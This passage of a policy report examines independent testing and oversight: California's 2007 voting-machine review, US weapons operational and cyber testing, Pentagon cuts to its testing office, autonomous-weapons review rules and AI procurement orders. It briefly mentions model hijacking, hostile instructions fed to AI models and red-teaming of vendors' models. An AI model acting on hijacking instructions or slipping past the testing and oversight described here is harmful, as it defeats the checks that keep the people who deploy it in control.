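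The timing also angered officials. A withdrawal of approval could only affect elections at least six months away, and California's presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, so Bowen had to decide by 5 August 2007. She announced her decision on 3 August. Weir called it "midnight madness" in the Los Angeles Times and warned that counties might have to print tens of millions of extra ballots.

Bowen agreed that the timetable was bad. In a July conference call recorded by the election officials' association (CACEO, 2007), she told county officials that she had expected the usual June primary when she planned the review. No vendor had delivered its material within the 30 days allowed. As a result, the public received the first reports on a Friday and could comment at a hearing the following Monday.

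The security expert Bruce Schneier thought California's effort to find and fix flaws was laudable but beside the point, because new flaws would always appear. He wanted vendors to build security into their products from the start. Weir agreed, but did not expect better machines to reach the market until about 2014. This is a strong argument for Bowen's emphasis on paper, because a hand count can expose a wrong result even if the researchers missed the flaw that caused it.

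### Why the state could act

Bowen had no decision of her own to defend, because the counties had bought the machines and an earlier secretary of state had approved them. If the counties had commissioned the review, they would have had to decide whether to restrict equipment they had just paid for.

The vendors couldn't ignore Bowen either, because losing certification would shut them out of the whole state. But an independent reviewer can be too strict as well as too lenient, and Bowen could impose expensive conditions without having to fund them. The counties could reasonably ask who would pay.

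Even with this authority, Bowen did not ban any of the three systems outright. Doing so would have left 43 counties looking for new equipment six months before a presidential primary. The state had the most power before the counties bought the machines, when it could refuse approval without disrupting an election.

### What became permanent

The larger hand count caused the longest dispute. San Diego and three other counties challenged it. In August 2008, the appeal court ruled that Bowen had the authority to require it, but that the rule was void because she had not followed the state's procedure for making regulations, which includes public notice and comment. The state introduced a similar rule as an emergency regulation that October, 13 days after voting by mail had begun.

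Bowen had wanted vendors to pay for the extra counting, according to *10% Hand Count in Close Races Overturned* (St John, 2008), a report for a San Diego radio station. But *Post Election Manual Tally (PEMT)* (Commission on State Mandates, 2014) found that the state had to reimburse counties for their work under the emergency regulation after the November 2008 election. Santa Barbara County had claimed $250,126 and estimated the statewide cost at $817,480. The regulation has since expired.

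Adversarial testing outlasted the hand-count rule. Bowen's office had announced that future certification applications would include the same security and accessibility tests, at an estimated cost to the vendor of $350,000 to $375,000 for a complete examination. By February 2008, a new ES&S system had gone through red-team testing and source-code review, according to a summary of test results from the California Secretary of State. The table compares this with the 2007 review, using the five questions from the first section.

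| Question | Existing systems, 2007 | The new ES&S system, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the testing? | Bowen's decision, under a duty to review systems periodically | The vendor's application for approval |
| How independent were the testers? | University-led teams working for the state | A consultancy working for the state |
| What could they examine? | Machines, source code and documents | The working system and its source code |
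| Who received the findings? | The state and the public, apart from sensitive details | The state and the public, apart from sensitive details |
| Who had stopping power? | The secretary of state | The secretary of state |

Testing before approval also puts the cost of delay on the vendor, which cannot sell the system until it passes. If the system fails, the county does not have to replace it, because the county has not yet bought it.

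Pew Charitable Trusts also credits the review with the spread of optical scanning in California and with limiting DREs to one per polling place in the vast majority of counties. Under California Statutes' *§ 19202 Certification or conditional approval required*, the conditions from 2007 and 2008 continue to apply to older systems still in use.

A thorough review did not ensure that the state heard about every fault found later. In December 2008 the blog kimalex (2008) reproduced a report about a fault in Diebold's vote-counting software that a local transparency project had uncovered. Two counties had apparently received instructions to work around it, but an election official said nobody had notified the state. Certification rules therefore also need to require vendors to report faults they discover after approval.

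The old Diebold systems took much longer to phase out. The California Secretary of State lists all of them as decertified as of August 2019, twelve years after the review. On 1 September 2026, the Texas Secretary of State suspended the version of Diebold's software that the California researchers had tested, after the software's current vendor, Liberty Vote, declined to submit it for re-examination (Texas Secretary of State, 2026).

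## Operational and cyber testing of US weapons

California made adversarial testing a condition of approving new voting machines only after its counties had bought flawed ones. Congress also changed its rules for weapons after some bad purchases. In 1983 it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Department of Defense. The Director's office, known as DOT&E, oversees operational tests, in which real users try out a finished or nearly finished weapon under realistic conditions. A major weapon cannot go into full-rate production until those tests are complete and Congress has received the Director's report. This rule is stricter than any testing rule that HealthCare.gov or Universal Credit faced, but it does not require the weapon to pass.

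### An independent director

In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace DOT&E to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office. In 1986 Congress also made DOT&E responsible for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and their crews survive being hit. Congress did so after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

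The armed services have their own test organisations, but they also want the weapons, so DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests and judges the results. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the President must choose a civilian Director without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The President can dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. These rules make the Director independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force, but give much less protection against the defence secretary, who can cut the office's staff.

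### What has to happen before full production

Once a weapon's design is stable, the manufacturer makes a limited number in a stage called low-rate initial production. Full-rate production comes later and normally commits much more money. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the defence department's training university, places the first full operational test after Milestone C, the decision to begin production. Testers therefore have real equipment to try, but the department has already started buying.

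The rule covers only major programmes. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, put the thresholds at $480 million for research and development or $2.79 billion for purchases, in 2014 prices. The department could also designate a cheaper programme as major.

The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter requires the Director to approve a test's plan and funding in writing before the test can start. The Director also decides how many weapons the testers need. The manufacturer's employees can take part only in jobs they would do for the weapon in combat. A test cannot consist only of computer models and paperwork.

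After the test, the Director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the defence secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The committees must receive the same text as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it. A rule like this would have made a difference to Robodebt, where officials removed the crucial word from the paper that Cabinet saw.

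Once the committees have the report, the department can approve full-rate production even if the Director thinks the weapon does not work or the testing was inadequate. The Director can hold up a programme by refusing to approve a poor test plan, but cannot veto the weapon itself. If the department sends a weapon to the troops before the full-rate decision, the law requires the Director to report as soon as practicable, but soldiers may already be relying on the weapon by then.

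The Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering provides another check, which can come earlier. At key decision points, it gives the defence secretary an independent technical risk assessment that covers cybersecurity among other topics. If the assessment comes before the design is settled, the department can still change the weapon cheaply. But the office's role is to advise, so a programme with a bad assessment can go ahead. The table applies the five questions from the first section to both checks.

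| Question | Technical risk assessment | Operational test and report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A key decision point in a programme | A planned move from low-rate to full-rate production |
| How independent are its authors? | An office outside the programme | The Director, with limits on the manufacturer's role |
| What may they examine? | Technical risks, including cybersecurity | The working weapon in realistic conditions |
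| Who receives the findings? | The defence secretary | The defence secretary, two under secretaries and Congress |
| Who has stopping power? | The department's leaders | The department's leaders, after receiving the report |

Congress can also refuse to pay for a weapon, which makes its right to the report valuable. In addition, an authorising official must judge a system's cybersecurity risk acceptable before the system enters operation, and HealthCare.gov needed a similar approval.

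### The 2018 review of cybersecurity

GAO's 2018 report drew on interviews at nine programme offices and tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could have endangered their missions. The Department of Defense was planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons at the time. GAO left out the names of the weapons so that it could publish the report.

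The testers generally needed only simple tools. A team of two got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Several weapons used commercial software with the default password, which testers could look up on the internet. One team put a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such timings mean little, because a real attacker could spend months trying.

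Weapon operators often failed to notice the test teams' attacks. One team went undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Another system detected the intrusion, but its warning indicator was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. The managers of HealthCare.gov had similarly become used to bad reports.

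Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test, nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, citing the protections they had installed. A list of protections is weak evidence of security because installed protections can still be bypassed. One tested system limited what each user could do but sent administrators' passwords across its internal network unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read them and bypass the limits.

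Some officials whose weapons had failed a test called it unrealistic because the testers had received inside information. The voting machine vendors had made the same objection in California and received much the same answer. Test organisations and the National Security Agency pointed out that a real enemy would have more time and money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. In at least one case the testers could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon depended on it. GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

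Flaws that testers found often went unrepaired. In one programme, testers returned to find that only one of 20 previously identified vulnerabilities had been fixed, and they used the others to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor error. In another programme, testers exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. These two examples do not show how many known flaws remain across the department.

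The problems began long before the tests. Until around 2014, many programmes had no high-level cybersecurity requirements, and their managers tried to avoid security tests by arguing that security was not required. Officials comparing possible designs did not consider whether one would be easier to attack than another. They could have examined this in an afternoon's pre-mortem at that stage, whereas adding security to a finished weapon is difficult and expensive.

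The department responded by issuing or updating at least 15 policies and guides on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2018, including making it a requirement for every programme in 2017. A 2015 law required the department to evaluate the vulnerabilities of each of its weapons by the end of 2019. GAO considered these measures progress but thought it was too early to tell whether new weapons were any more secure.

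In a wider review of testing policy published in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers in planning how to acquire a weapon. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

### The F-35 decision

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter went through the whole legal procedure. It entered service in 2015, three years before its formal operational testing began. In its report for 2019, DOT&E found that none of the three versions was meeting its reliability goals. The Air Force version had already flown 75,000 hours, by which point the programme had expected it to meet them.

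The tests took five years. According to DOT&E, they finished in September 2023 and its report followed in February 2024. On 12 March 2024, the department announced that it had approved full-rate production. The trade publication Defense Daily calls the shortcomings described in the February report serious. The public could not judge them at the time because the report was classified. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later obtained a redacted version of part of the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

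The department approved faster production even though, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the government was then in the middle of a nearly year-long pause in accepting new aircraft. In January 2025 DOT&E reported that the programme had shown "no improvement" in meeting its guidelines for developing and testing software (Mesch 2025, *DOT&E*).

The department plans to buy 2,470 of the aircraft. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* puts the cost of modernising, maintaining and operating them until 2088 at more than $2 trillion, or over $800 million each. Given that cost, a critical report seems reason to delay the decision by more than a month.

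POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* argues that current law does not give Congress enough oversight. The Defense Department did follow the procedure, completing the tests and waiting for the report. But "low-rate" production had continued for years, and by March 2024 the armed services had been flying the F-35 for nine years. Cancelling it would have left them without a fighter they had planned around.

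Buying a flawed weapon can also be reasonable, because the one it replaces may be worse. The law allows, but does not require, the armed services to send Congress a comparison with older equipment when the Director reports on a new weapon. The services have an incentive to submit one only when it favors the new weapon.

### How much delay testing causes

Defence secretary Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, as reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He meant that the department would accept more failed purchases so that troops did not have to fight without equipment they needed. The argument is serious because soldiers can also die waiting for a weapon that is still in testing.

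Suppose the Army builds a new vehicle at a low rate of 20 a year and plans to increase this to 200 at full-rate production. If a test delays the increase by six months, the Army has 90 fewer vehicles at the end of that period. If it skips the test and discovers a serious fault after two years of full-rate production, it has 400 vehicles to repair. An army that expects a war within months might reasonably want the 90 vehicles. In peacetime, the test looks like the better choice unless faults are rare, and GAO found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly every major programme tested.

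The department would need to know how much delay testing causes to decide how far to cut it. In his order to shrink DOT&E, Hegseth said that some of the office's work affected the department's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. But as of May 2026, the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to Senator Warren's office.

Operational testing of the F-35 was extremely slow, but pilots were flying the aircraft before it started and production continued throughout. The case therefore offers little support for the theory that independent tests keep weapons from the troops. The tests did delay the formal move to full-rate production, but it is hard to say by how much, because the aircraft also had reliability and software problems.

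Testing can slow software updates. Officials in one weapons programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. They had good reason to be careful, because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. But the weapon remained exposed to a known vulnerability in the meantime. The programme was doing this testing itself, so cutting DOT&E would not have made it quicker.

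DOT&E accepts that testing could be faster. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between the manufacturer's tests, development tests and final operational tests. Testers would collect useful data from the beginning and find faults while they are still cheap to fix. GAO also wants testers involved earlier. This seems the most promising way to save time, but it carries some risk to independence because DOT&E would depend more on data from the companies whose products it judges. The office would also need staff to attend more meetings and read more results.

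### The 2025 cut to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff to 30 civilians and 15 members of the armed forces, and ended its contractor support. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

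Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94, including military personnel. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On either count, the office lost more than half its people. It had recovered to 45 civilian posts by September 2025 and still had 45 in January 2026.

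The recovery was uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five and then returned to nine. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had only five in January 2026. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general. Their replacements are more junior, which could matter when they have to tell a general that a favoured weapon has failed.

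DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. The number fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Staff told GAO that they had each taken on more programmes, some in areas they did not know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. For about two months, staff also could not access test data that a contractor managed.

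These warnings come from people whose own office had just shrunk. GAO found a greater risk but did not confirm that a faulty weapon had reached the troops. *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports former officials' view that DOT&E's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not, since the armed services would continue their own tests. But Congress created the office because it did not want to rely on the services' word. An undocumented fault may also take years to be discovered, so the lack of a known case after one year is only mildly reassuring.

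The official reason for the cuts was efficiency, but critics suspected another motive. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. If the reports are right, the episode shows how a defence secretary can weaken an inconvenient reviewer without dismissing the Director and having to explain the dismissal to Congress.

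The cut came while the department was making more use of a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, which DOT&E's legal mandate does not expressly cover. In the 2024 financial year the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Its staff worried that the armed services could choose the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The Canadian questionnaire has a similar weakness, because a department's own answers determine how much scrutiny a system gets.

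In response, Congress used the defence act for the 2026 financial year to require the defence secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Congress also asked DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not received the report by May 2026. In June the office was still analysing whether its staff could handle the work.

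### Test reports leave the public website

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and reaching them through the site now required a government access card. According to Defense News, a defence official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. But POGO found on 17 August that anyone who knew the addresses could still open many of the files, and it published its own copies. POGO thinks the removal breaks the law, which requires an annual report that is fit for public release and a public website to post it on.

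The official concern has some basis, since a machine can search thousands of pages for patterns that a human analyst would miss. But Congress had already addressed the risk of revealing too much by allowing a classified report alongside the public one. Foreign governments have also had up to 25 years to save copies. Those most likely to lose access are voters, journalists and officials elsewhere who want to learn from the faults testers found. Warren and Norcross asked the department to explain itself by 26 August and to restore the reports.

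## Buying military AI: review rules and speed orders, 2023–2026

The law on operational testing usually takes effect after the US defence department has begun buying a weapon. Some weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before development can begin. The department introduced this rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Three years later the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its staff to remove whatever slowed the adoption of AI, and counted testing among the possible obstacles.

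### Which weapons need a senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a drone sent to attack one particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead tells it to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the operator has selected a type of target rather than a specific group.

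Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. A crew facing a volley of missiles may have no time to approve each shot. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and those that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

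The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Whether an AI weapon needs senior review depends largely on the definition of "semi-autonomous". Software can find, identify and rank targets without triggering that review, as long as an operator decides which ones to select. An operator who approves forty suggestions an hour and one who spends a day studying a single target could both count as making that decision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank article, notes that the 2012 policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The current directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment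 over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The part of the armed forces that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. It can ask a working group of officials whether a review is necessary, and the department's purchasing guidance is supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to make clearer who decides whether a weapon needs review.

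### What the officials have to verify

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. Before formal development, the project needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They must verify that the drone will stay within the area and time limits its commander intends, and that it will break off the attack or get an operator's input if it can't. The design must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and limit the chance of a failure and the damage one would do. The officials also need to see a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

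The Army must return for a second review before it can use the drone in operations. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials look at test results as well as plans. Testers must have tried the drone under realistic conditions, including things an enemy might do to it, and shown that the Army can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators need training and controls they can understand. Lawyers must have completed their review, and the Army must have a way to detect changes in the drone's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

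| Question | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the review? | A plan to develop an autonomous weapon that has no exemption | A plan to put that weapon into operational use |
| How independent are the reviewers? | Senior officials outside the project but inside the department | Senior officials outside the project but inside the department |
| What may they examine? | The design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review | Test results, training, controls and the full legal review |
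| Who receives the findings? | The approving officials | The approving officials |
| Who has stopping power? | Any of the three, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Any of the three, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |

On paper, this is a much stronger gate than the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's report, which the department can ignore. It also comes while the design is still easy to change.

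A pre-mortem would suit the directive, although the directive does not require one and the Army could probably pass the first review with a well-written file. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, decoys, jamming and situations that nobody anticipated. For each item on that list, a team could imagine that the drone had destroyed a water tanker and ask how it happened.

The rules on testing are more demanding. They call for an analysis of unexpected behaviour and for tests against "adaptive adversaries", which comes close to requiring a red team. They also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to weapons bought through the faster routes that the testing office does not always oversee. That office is supposed to oversee the standards for these tests, but it lost more than half its staff in 2025.

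### Waivers and an unknown record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review requirements. The directive's one-sentence waiver provision does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require anyone to tell Congress. With a waiver, the Army would still have to test its drone and consult a lawyer under separate rules, but the three senior officials would not have to check the results.

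The public does not know how often the department has used either the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no project had met the conditions or every project that did had received a waiver. Congressional researchers also found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the process, according to Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems".

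Seven years without a review could mean that the rule discouraged the armed forces from proposing risky weapons, which would be a kind of success. It could also mean that they kept an operator nominally in charge to avoid review. The department could help settle this by publishing yearly counts of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers, without naming any weapons.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

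On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the whole department. The strategy commits the department to seven "pace-setting" projects (Department of War, 2026). One will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another will give the department's three million staff access to leading AI models.

Hegseth also told the department's chief digital and AI office to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a vendor that wants two months for military testing could be at a disadvantage.

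*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper on how the armed services buy AI, reports that they routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need a separate assessment before it can use the same software in the field. If a vendor releases a new model every four months and approval takes six months, troops will never have the current model. If approval takes one month, they will have it three-quarters of the time.

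But the newest model is not always the safest, as the hijacking contest described earlier showed.

Hegseth's memorandum treats slow approvals mainly as barriers. It requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include authorisations to operate, testing and certification, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. That claim is plausible for a chatbot that summarises meetings but much less so for software that recommends targets, and the memorandum does not distinguish between them.

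The incentives also favour speed. Project leaders must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. "Mission impact" could include the harm from a system's mistakes, but the memorandum does not require anyone to count those mistakes.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. Suppose the department uses a model to label buildings in aerial photographs, and the current version mistakes a civilian building for a military one in 0.5% of cases. If a new version made this mistake twice as often, testers would need about 4,700 photographs of civilian buildings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A computer could process them in a day if someone had already collected and labelled them. According to Courtney, the department's test manual requires the government's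 test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so the vendor can't simply supply the photographs.

Testing the people who use the software takes longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes an air combat programme in which test pilots could take over from an AI, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Operators can presumably also make the opposite mistake and trust a system that is wrong. The department would need realistic exercises to discover either problem, and it could hardly organise a new one each time a vendor updated its model.

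The Federation proposes that the department do more of the work before signing a contract. Vendors would have to take part in standard tests of their products, and a team inside the department would use its knowledge of real threats to attack the models before deployment. This would save time later, but according to the proposal, the department still lacks enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

### Which requirements can give way

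Congress had passed its own AI rules a few weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, as part of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year. The act became law on 18 December 2025. As Courtney describes it, section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write an AI security policy covering threats such as tampering with a model, stealing it or feeding it hostile instructions. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI that build on the department's existing cybersecurity rules. Section 1533 required the department to set up a team by June to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures.

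Hegseth's board cannot waive an act of Congress. Many of the other checks on military AI are only department policy, so they are much less protected.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major weapon before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| A policy on AI security and a framework for assessing models | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | No, the department must produce them |
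| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently |
| Testing of weapons that the statute does not cover | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently |

Congress told the department to write the testing procedures in the second row, but the procedures themselves may be ordinary policy rather than law. Unless the law also requires every model to pass the tests, the board might be able to waive the procedures for a particular project.

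The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so the two rules could easily conflict. Suppose the company that makes the Army's drone replaces its AI model every few months. The directive requires two new senior reviews if a changed algorithm takes the weapon outside its earlier approval. Read literally, the memorandum would let the board waive those reviews without the urgent military need that the directive requires for a waiver. The under secretary for research and engineering, who was told to set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

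Writing the senior review into law would remove much of this ambiguity. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 financial year that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also set criteria for testing, require a way for operators to intervene, and create a store of information on failures and near misses. It would give more work to the testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop these weapons. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

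The directive may change first. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). The department does not appear to have published a new version by the 3 September deadline or since. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, calls the memorandum a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought it could radically change the American approach to AI in war. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also calls for assurance that AI systems in use are robust and controllable, so the department might keep the testing rules even if it relaxes the approval requirements.

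Vendors may also find it harder to object to risky uses. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz explain that Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, and that Trump's memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The government can reasonably argue that commanders, not software companies, should decide how to fight, but the vendor often knows best where its model fails. A company that considers its model too unreliable for choosing targets now has a reason to keep quiet, unless its contract makes clear that a technical warning is not a refusal to cooperate.

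### The October 2026 purchasing guidance

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, sent purchasing officials guidance on buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The guidance implements the White House's civilian memorandum on "unbiased AI", which asks for truthful, ideologically neutral models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that officials must follow these principles but can adapt the guidance's templates to the risk of each purchase.

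The templates cover three steps. The office that needs the model chooses what the vendor must disclose, the tender lists the documents bidders must provide, and the contract makes the principles enforceable. Officials must obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies, though a company that only resells someone else's model may have less to give them.

This means the department asks for evidence in the tender, before it commits to a supplier. It could use the same procedure to ask bidders for their red-team results, the failures they have not fixed and the uses they consider unsafe. But the guidance concerns truthfulness and neutrality, and a model could meet both principles and still be easy for an enemy to hijack. The guidance also relies on documents from the vendor.

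### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. In June, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings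 by 26 November.

Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required a senior review of Maven. If people chose the targets from the software's suggestions, Maven was at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from that review. It may not have been a weapon, in which case the directive's testing rules did not apply either.

Britain's rules depend less on whether a system counts as a weapon. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to targeting software whether or not anyone called it a weapon. Each main defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles. However, this officer works for the same organisation that wants to use the software.

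Without the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside the department can say whether earlier testing would have saved the children in Minab. If the software misread a recent photograph, testers with enough labelled images might have found the fault. If it correctly processed an old record that listed the school as a military building, it could have passed every accuracy test, and the department would have needed a limit on the age of its data. A pre-mortem might well have led to such a limit, because an outdated record is an obvious reason for a strike to go wrong. If somebody warned that the building was a school and nobody acted, more testing would have made little difference. The AI may also have had nothing to do with the choice of target.

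The number of strikes also does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but planners could have prepared many of them months earlier, and many teams could have worked at once. According to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. To find out whether it was enough in Minab, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the people approving the strike could see and how long they spent on it. The Senate committee's bill would require AI weapons to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets, which would give investigators some of this evidence after a future strike.

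## US civilian rules for buying AI, 2024–2026

The White House's rules for buying and using AI apply to most federal agencies but exempt national security systems, so they would not normally cover targeting software like Maven. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a benefit, how doctors treat a patient or whom investigators suspect of a crime. For 11 days in 2025, the rules required agencies to obtain red-team results when seeking bids for certain AI products. The current rules don't require this, but they instruct agencies to test their riskiest AI and to stop using it if they have not completed a list of checks.

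### Red-team results in the 2024 memorandum

The requirement came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Shalanda Young, then its director, signed purchasing memorandum M-24-18 on 24 September 2024, and the White House announced it on 3 October in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

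Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to require vendors by contract to hand over documents on their testing. The documents had to cover the findings of internal and external red teams and the steps the vendor had taken to fix any problems. They also had to be detailed enough for an agency to understand the basis for the vendor's conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. Agencies could choose which risks the documents covered. Young suggested nine, including false information, breaches of privacy, bias, and information about chemical and nuclear dangers.

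This was more useful than only telling vendors to red-team, because it also covered what they had done about the findings, and plans for acting on findings are often vague. But it set no minimum amount of testing, so a vendor could have complied after very little testing.

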